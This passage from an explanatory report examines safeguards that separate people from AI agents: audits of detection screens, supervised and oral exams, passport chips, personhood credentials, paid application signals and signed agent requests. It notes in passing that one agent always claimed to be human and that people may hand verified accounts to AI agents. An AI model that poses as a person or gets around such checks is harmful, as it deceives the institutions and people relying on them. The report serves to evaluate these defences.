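Each round should include some agents from the previous one. If the screen still catches the old agents but misses the new ones, the agents have changed. If it misses both, the screen is more likely at fault, for example because of a software update. With about 60 seeded items per round, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 70%. Detecting smaller falls takes far more items. The auditor should replace the items regularly and keep them confidential, because a supplier that has seen them could improve its score without improving the screen.

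A bad result also casts doubt on cases the safeguard has already accepted. If a screen caught 90% of seeded agents in January and 20% in July, it could have started failing at any time in between. The owner should start the next deep checks with cases accepted during those months, working back from July until the number of missed agents falls to its earlier level.

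## Safeguards that do not rely on human limits

Regular retesting shows when a screen has stopped working, but a screen that depends on people being slow or easily bored will probably fail again when a better model arrives. Other safeguards rely on things like a person's physical presence, a cryptographic key, a scarce token or an agent's own declaration. None of these requires agents to be worse than people at a task. But each proves less than its owner may assume, and most do not reliably stop a person from passing the check and then letting an agent do the work.

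### Supervised rooms and in-person identification

An AI agent cannot take an exam in person. If staff check identities at the door and control every device in the room, the answers come from the student whose name is on the paper, however capable AI becomes. The main remaining weakness is hidden devices, such as smart glasses.

Supervised rooms exclude some online students, but a university does not have to supervise every assessment. McMaster University distinguishes assessment of learning from assessment for learning, such as practice quizzes. If only supervised exams counted towards the grade, a student who used an agent to complete the practice quizzes would gain no marks from it.

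A bank can similarly ask customers to visit a branch, where a generated face is useless. Staff may still accept a forged document, and some people will lend their identity or fingerprints for money, as in the North Korean job schemes. The bank also cannot tell from the visit who uses the account afterwards. If every firm required a visit, the burden would fall mostly on people who live far from a branch or have difficulty travelling.

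### Oral examinations

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes students at New York University who submitted good written analyses but could not explain a single decision in them. An oral exam tests a student's current understanding of the material, not who wrote the essay. A student who had AI write a draft and then mastered the subject can therefore pass, which is reasonable if the course is meant to certify understanding.

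A student who cannot explain an answer has not necessarily cheated. *Oral exams in support of academic integrity* (Qi and Schurgers, 2022) reports that some of these students at the University of California San Diego had committed misconduct, but others had memorised procedures without understanding them. Some students did markedly better when they could talk through their reasoning. Honest students also felt mistrusted, so the instructors began presenting the oral exams as a learning opportunity.

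The main drawback of oral exams is the staff time they take. One of the two instructors gave 15-minute exams to all 150 students in a course, which took 37.5 hours of questioning, or 8 to 10 hours each when shared with three teaching assistants. Qi and Schurgers put the practical limit at about 30 students per examiner and do not necessarily recommend oral exams for academic integrity alone.

*Improving Engineering Students' Learning through Oral Exams*, by Sandoval, Delson and colleagues, reports that their wider project gave over 7,000 oral exams to about 3,500 students in three years. Funding can still run out. Evisions describes a successful programme that ended with its US government grant because the institution could not afford to continue it. Group formats are quicker. In *The Conversational Exam*, Barba and Stegner (2026) describe examining 58 students in two days by having small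 groups write code and explain it as they worked.

Oral exams are more reliable when examiners use the same questions and marking criteria. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies from medical and related education. Structured exams had a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.75, a measure of how consistently the parts of an exam rank the same students, where 1 is perfect. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* gives a range of 0.65 to 0.88 for structured exams and 0.24 to 0.50 for conventional ones.

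But examiners do not always agree. In the review, a measure of their agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, and two-thirds of the studies identified differences between examiners as a problem. A structured oral exam can reasonably contribute to a grade, but one short conversation is weak evidence in a misconduct case.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos tried to reduce the cost of oral exams by automating the questions and the grading. A voice AI examined 73 students on their own projects and a case study. Three AI models then graded each transcript, read one another's assessments and revised their scores. At full price, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40, compared with roughly $25 for two human graders. After revision, all three models gave the same score 74% of the time in one class and 86% in the other, although models can agree and still be wrong.

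The students took this exam wherever and whenever they liked, recording themselves on a webcam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos assume that students "cannot improvise consistent answers" about work they did not do. That may be true of a student working alone, but not of one who reads out answers from another AI. Without a supervised room, the exam relies on the same human limit as a video interview. The recorded talks that STOC requires share this weakness.

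### Reading the chip in a passport

Many passports contain a chip that a phone can read. It stores the holder's details and photo, and a digital signature that the issuing country calculated from them with a secret key. Anyone with the country's public key can check the signature. If a forger changes the name or the photo, the check fails, so a bank no longer has to judge whether a picture of the document looks genuine.

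A perfect copy of the data would still have a valid signature. To detect copies, many chips hold another secret key that a reader cannot extract. The reader sends the chip a random challenge, and only a chip with that key can answer correctly. Passing both checks is strong evidence that the passport is real and its data unaltered.

Neither check shows who is holding the passport. The bank must still compare the photo with a live face, and that step has the same weaknesses as in any other remote check. The method also excludes anyone without a chipped passport or a suitable phone. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document.

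### Personhood credentials

Many websites do not need to know who their users are. A discussion forum may only want to stop one person from running 500 accounts. Adler and colleagues propose a "personhood credential", which would let users prove that they are real people without revealing which people they are. It would work as follows:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government, and provides evidence that depends on an event in the physical world. A passport could count, because its holder once had to obtain it in person.
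2. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential. It then issues one, which the person stores on a device, and keeps as little information as possible.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the same person tries to open another account with that credential, the website can recognise the pseudonym and refuse. Other websites receive different pseudonyms, so they cannot use them to link the person's activity, even with the issuer's help.
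5. The credential expires, or the holder must periodically confirm that they still control it, which makes stolen or sold credentials less useful.

Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that none gains too much power. A person could then hold one credential from each. If a website accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would need credentials from at least 2,000 people. Better AI would not reduce that number, as long as each issuer gave credentials only to real people and only one to each person.

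The proposal assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. These are limits of machines, like the one behind a CAPTCHA, so they may not last. Cryptography at least rests on mathematical problems that are hard for both people and AI, and engineers can replace a method that researchers have weakened.

*Personhood credentials* argues for these credentials but does not test a working system. Its three corresponding authors had ties to OpenAI or Microsoft, and OpenAI's chief executive co-founded the company behind World ID, a similar system. The paper says it does not endorse any particular system.

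It also sets out serious objections. The pseudonyms protect only the credential, so a website could still recognise someone through ordinary browser tracking. A dishonest website could trick users into uploading an identity document by claiming they must renew their credential. Some people may stop speaking freely because they fear being identified, even if the cryptography works.

Refugees may also struggle to obtain a credential, and a hostile government could deny one to dissidents. Other users might dismiss anything said by someone without one. Credentials also make bans harder to escape, which helps against repeat abusers but hurts people a website has banned by mistake. Adler and colleagues suggest several issuers, independent audits and ways to recover a lost credential, which would reduce these risks but not remove them.

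### Paid and limited signals

When applications take little effort to write, a platform can limit them directly by charging a small fee or giving each applicant a few tokens. LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, written for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes two experiments with these methods on a large online labour market in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

*Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that tested whether workers on a platform would reveal how much time they had for new jobs. The platform already let them state this for free. When it introduced that feature, 45% of workers claimed more than 30 hours a week, but 88.6% did in the months before the experiment. By then, workers who claimed more than 30 hours accepted 37.9% of employers' invitations, almost the same share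 as those who said they were available "as needed" (37.8%).

The platform then offered 243,126 workers an "Available Now" badge for about 30 cents a week. It showed the badges to a random half of 84,425 employers, without changing the order of search results. Employers who could see the badges formed 2.63% more contracts, and workers without badges did not lose out overall. Two years later, workers still received about 50% more invitations while renting the badge.

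The other experiment, reported in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025), let workers bid for one of three places at the top of an employer's list of applicants. It involved 106,788 employers and about 3.7 million applications. Some employers saw the winning bidders' "boosted" applications at the top with a label, others saw them there without one, and a control group saw the ordinary list.

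| What the experiment measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Hiring rate of boosted applications in the control group, compared with others | About twice as high |
| Increase in the chance of being hired from a boost with a label | 40.8% |
| Part of that increase due to the higher position | About 80% |
| Part due to the label | About 20% |
| Change in employers' total hires | None detected |

The first result suggests that workers chose to boost applications that were already stronger. But paying mainly bought applicants a better position, and employers hired boosted applicants instead of others. LaMontagne reports that employers who saw the label were more likely to rehire the same worker. The April 2025 paper found no detectable difference in spending or ratings after hiring, so the evidence for better matches is mixed.

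Paid promotion can also make a market worse. In an experiment with 465,000 employers, moving "premium membership" workers to the top of search results lowered overall hiring by 0.9% (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025, *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?*). One possible reason is that a membership is weaker evidence of a worker's interest in a particular job than a bid for that job.

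A fee separates applicants if stronger ones expect to gain more from paying it. Suppose paying to boost an application raises anyone's chance of an interview by 4 percentage points, and the job is worth $100. A stronger worker who is hired after half of their interviews gains $2 on average (0.04 × 0.5 × $100). A weaker worker who is hired after a tenth of theirs gains 40 cents. If the fee is $1, only the stronger worker should pay. But if AI helps the weaker worker do equally well in interviews, both will pay and the fee will no longer separate them.

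An agent can spend tokens as easily as a person, so a payment shows only that someone thought the application was worth the price, not who wrote it. A fee also takes a larger share of poorer applicants' income, which a fixed allowance avoids. LaMontagne describes a trial by the recruitment software company Greenhouse in which applicants could flag only a limited number of "dream jobs". An allowance works only if the platform stops people from opening extra accounts to get more tokens, which may require an identity check or a personhood credential.

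### Agents that identify themselves

Websites can currently recognise openly automated visitors by the name their software gives or by their network address. Anyone can copy a name, and many customers of a cloud company may share its addresses. The signed requests that Blackboard supports would be more reliable. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how they would work. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

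An agent's provider keeps a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then recognise later requests from the same provider and decide whether to admit, limit or block them.

A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's key signed the request, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a user authorised the request. A provider with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the system for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

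The standard was still a draft in September 2026. The blog post *web-bot-auth* gives 30 April 2026 as the working group's target for submitting its specifications for approval. Websites can already check these signatures, and the internet company Cloudflare, where Meunier works, does so. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let agents state their purpose and how many requests they expect to make. There appears to be no public count of how many agents sign their requests or how many websites check them.

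Disclosure depends on the agent's developer and user cooperating. Most commercial agents that completed Xu and Malkin's survey admitted using AI when asked, but Westwood's agent always claimed to be human. Adler and colleagues suggest that if trustworthy agents verify themselves, website operators could become suspicious of agents that do not. This works only for recognisable agents, because operators have no reason to expect an agent that passes for a person to verify itself as an agent.

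Disclosure can therefore fail silently as well: signed traffic may grow while a website still counts an unknown number of unsigned agents as people.

### When a genuine person delegates the work

A credential can show that a person exists, but not that the person did the work. The table covers the case where a real person passes each safeguard honestly but wants an agent to do the task.

| Safeguard | What passing shows | What the person can still delegate |
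|---|---|---|
| Supervised exam | This student answered in this room | Nothing during the exam, unless a device gets in |
| In-person oral exam | This student can explain the material | Earlier work, if the student then learns it |
| Passport chip and face match | The document is genuine and its owner probably took part | Everything after the check |
| Personhood credential | The holder of a valid credential approved this use | Everything after the check |
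| Paid signal | Someone thought the application was worth the price | The application and the payment |
| Signed request | A particular provider's agent sent the request | Everything, but openly |

A personhood credential limits how many accounts one person can run, but it doesn't control who or what uses each account. Suppose a survey panel has 1,000 real members, 100 of whom use agents to answer. All 1,000 could get the credential, so a tenth of the answers would still come from agents. The credential would help much more if the panel also had 5,000 invented members, since it should keep nearly all of them out.

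Adler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn of "authentication farms", in which people would verify accounts and then hand them to AI, much as paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for bots. More frequent identity checks show that the account holder is still available, but not that they are the one answering the questions.

A website that wants to ban delegation to AI agents would need to look for signs of them, such as an account that is active at all hours. That sign works only because people sleep, so the website is again relying on a human limit. Some CAPTCHAs and surveys record typing and pointer movements, and they rely on similar differences between people and agents.

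The threat of losing a credential could deter some people, but only if the website catches enough of them. If an account is worth $500 to its owner and the website catches one in 50 people who delegate to an agent, the expected loss is $10. Someone who saves more than that by delegating has little financial reason to stop.

### Judging conduct, and when a human is the point

Many businesses have no reason to object to customers delegating tasks to agents. An online shop needs its customers to pay, and it makes little difference whether a person or an agent fills in the order form. The shop could admit agents that identify themselves and judge them by their conduct, such as whether they pay and how many requests they make.

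This approach has several advantages. The shop would soon notice an unpaid order, whereas it might never learn that an agent had solved its CAPTCHA. People who struggle with puzzles or complicated websites could let an agent shop for them. By contrast, blocking every agent that identifies itself gives honest developers a reason not to sign their requests.

A personhood credential could make agents' owners more accountable. Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace where each agent is linked to a real but anonymous person. If an agent cheated and its owner did nothing about it, the marketplace could bar the owner from using verified agents. It could also detect one buyer using several agents to make low offers, which might otherwise convince a seller that an item was worth less.

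Judging conduct works less well when each action looks harmless. One agent that books a restaurant table and cancels is a minor nuisance, but a thousand could leave the restaurant empty, so the restaurant would still need a limit per person or a deposit. Some harm also can't be undone by the time anyone discovers it, so a bank could not safely open accounts for everyone and wait to see who launders money.

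Other activities need human participants to serve their purpose. An agent's answer is useless in a survey of public opinion, even if the agent identifies itself as one. In a public consultation, the number of people who hold a view may matter. Adler and colleagues cite nearly 18 million bot-generated comments in a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation. Credentials could have stopped one person from posing as thousands, while still letting people use AI to express their own views.

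An exam has to measure the student's own ability, so a supervised room or an oral exam is worth the cost when the result matters. Surveys also need a person's own answers, but they are harder to protect because researchers can rarely afford to put every respondent in a room. Credentials and signatures can't detect a real panel member who lets an agent finish the questionnaire, so researchers would still need an outside comparison, such as the random-sample survey that contradicted YouGov's churchgoing figures.
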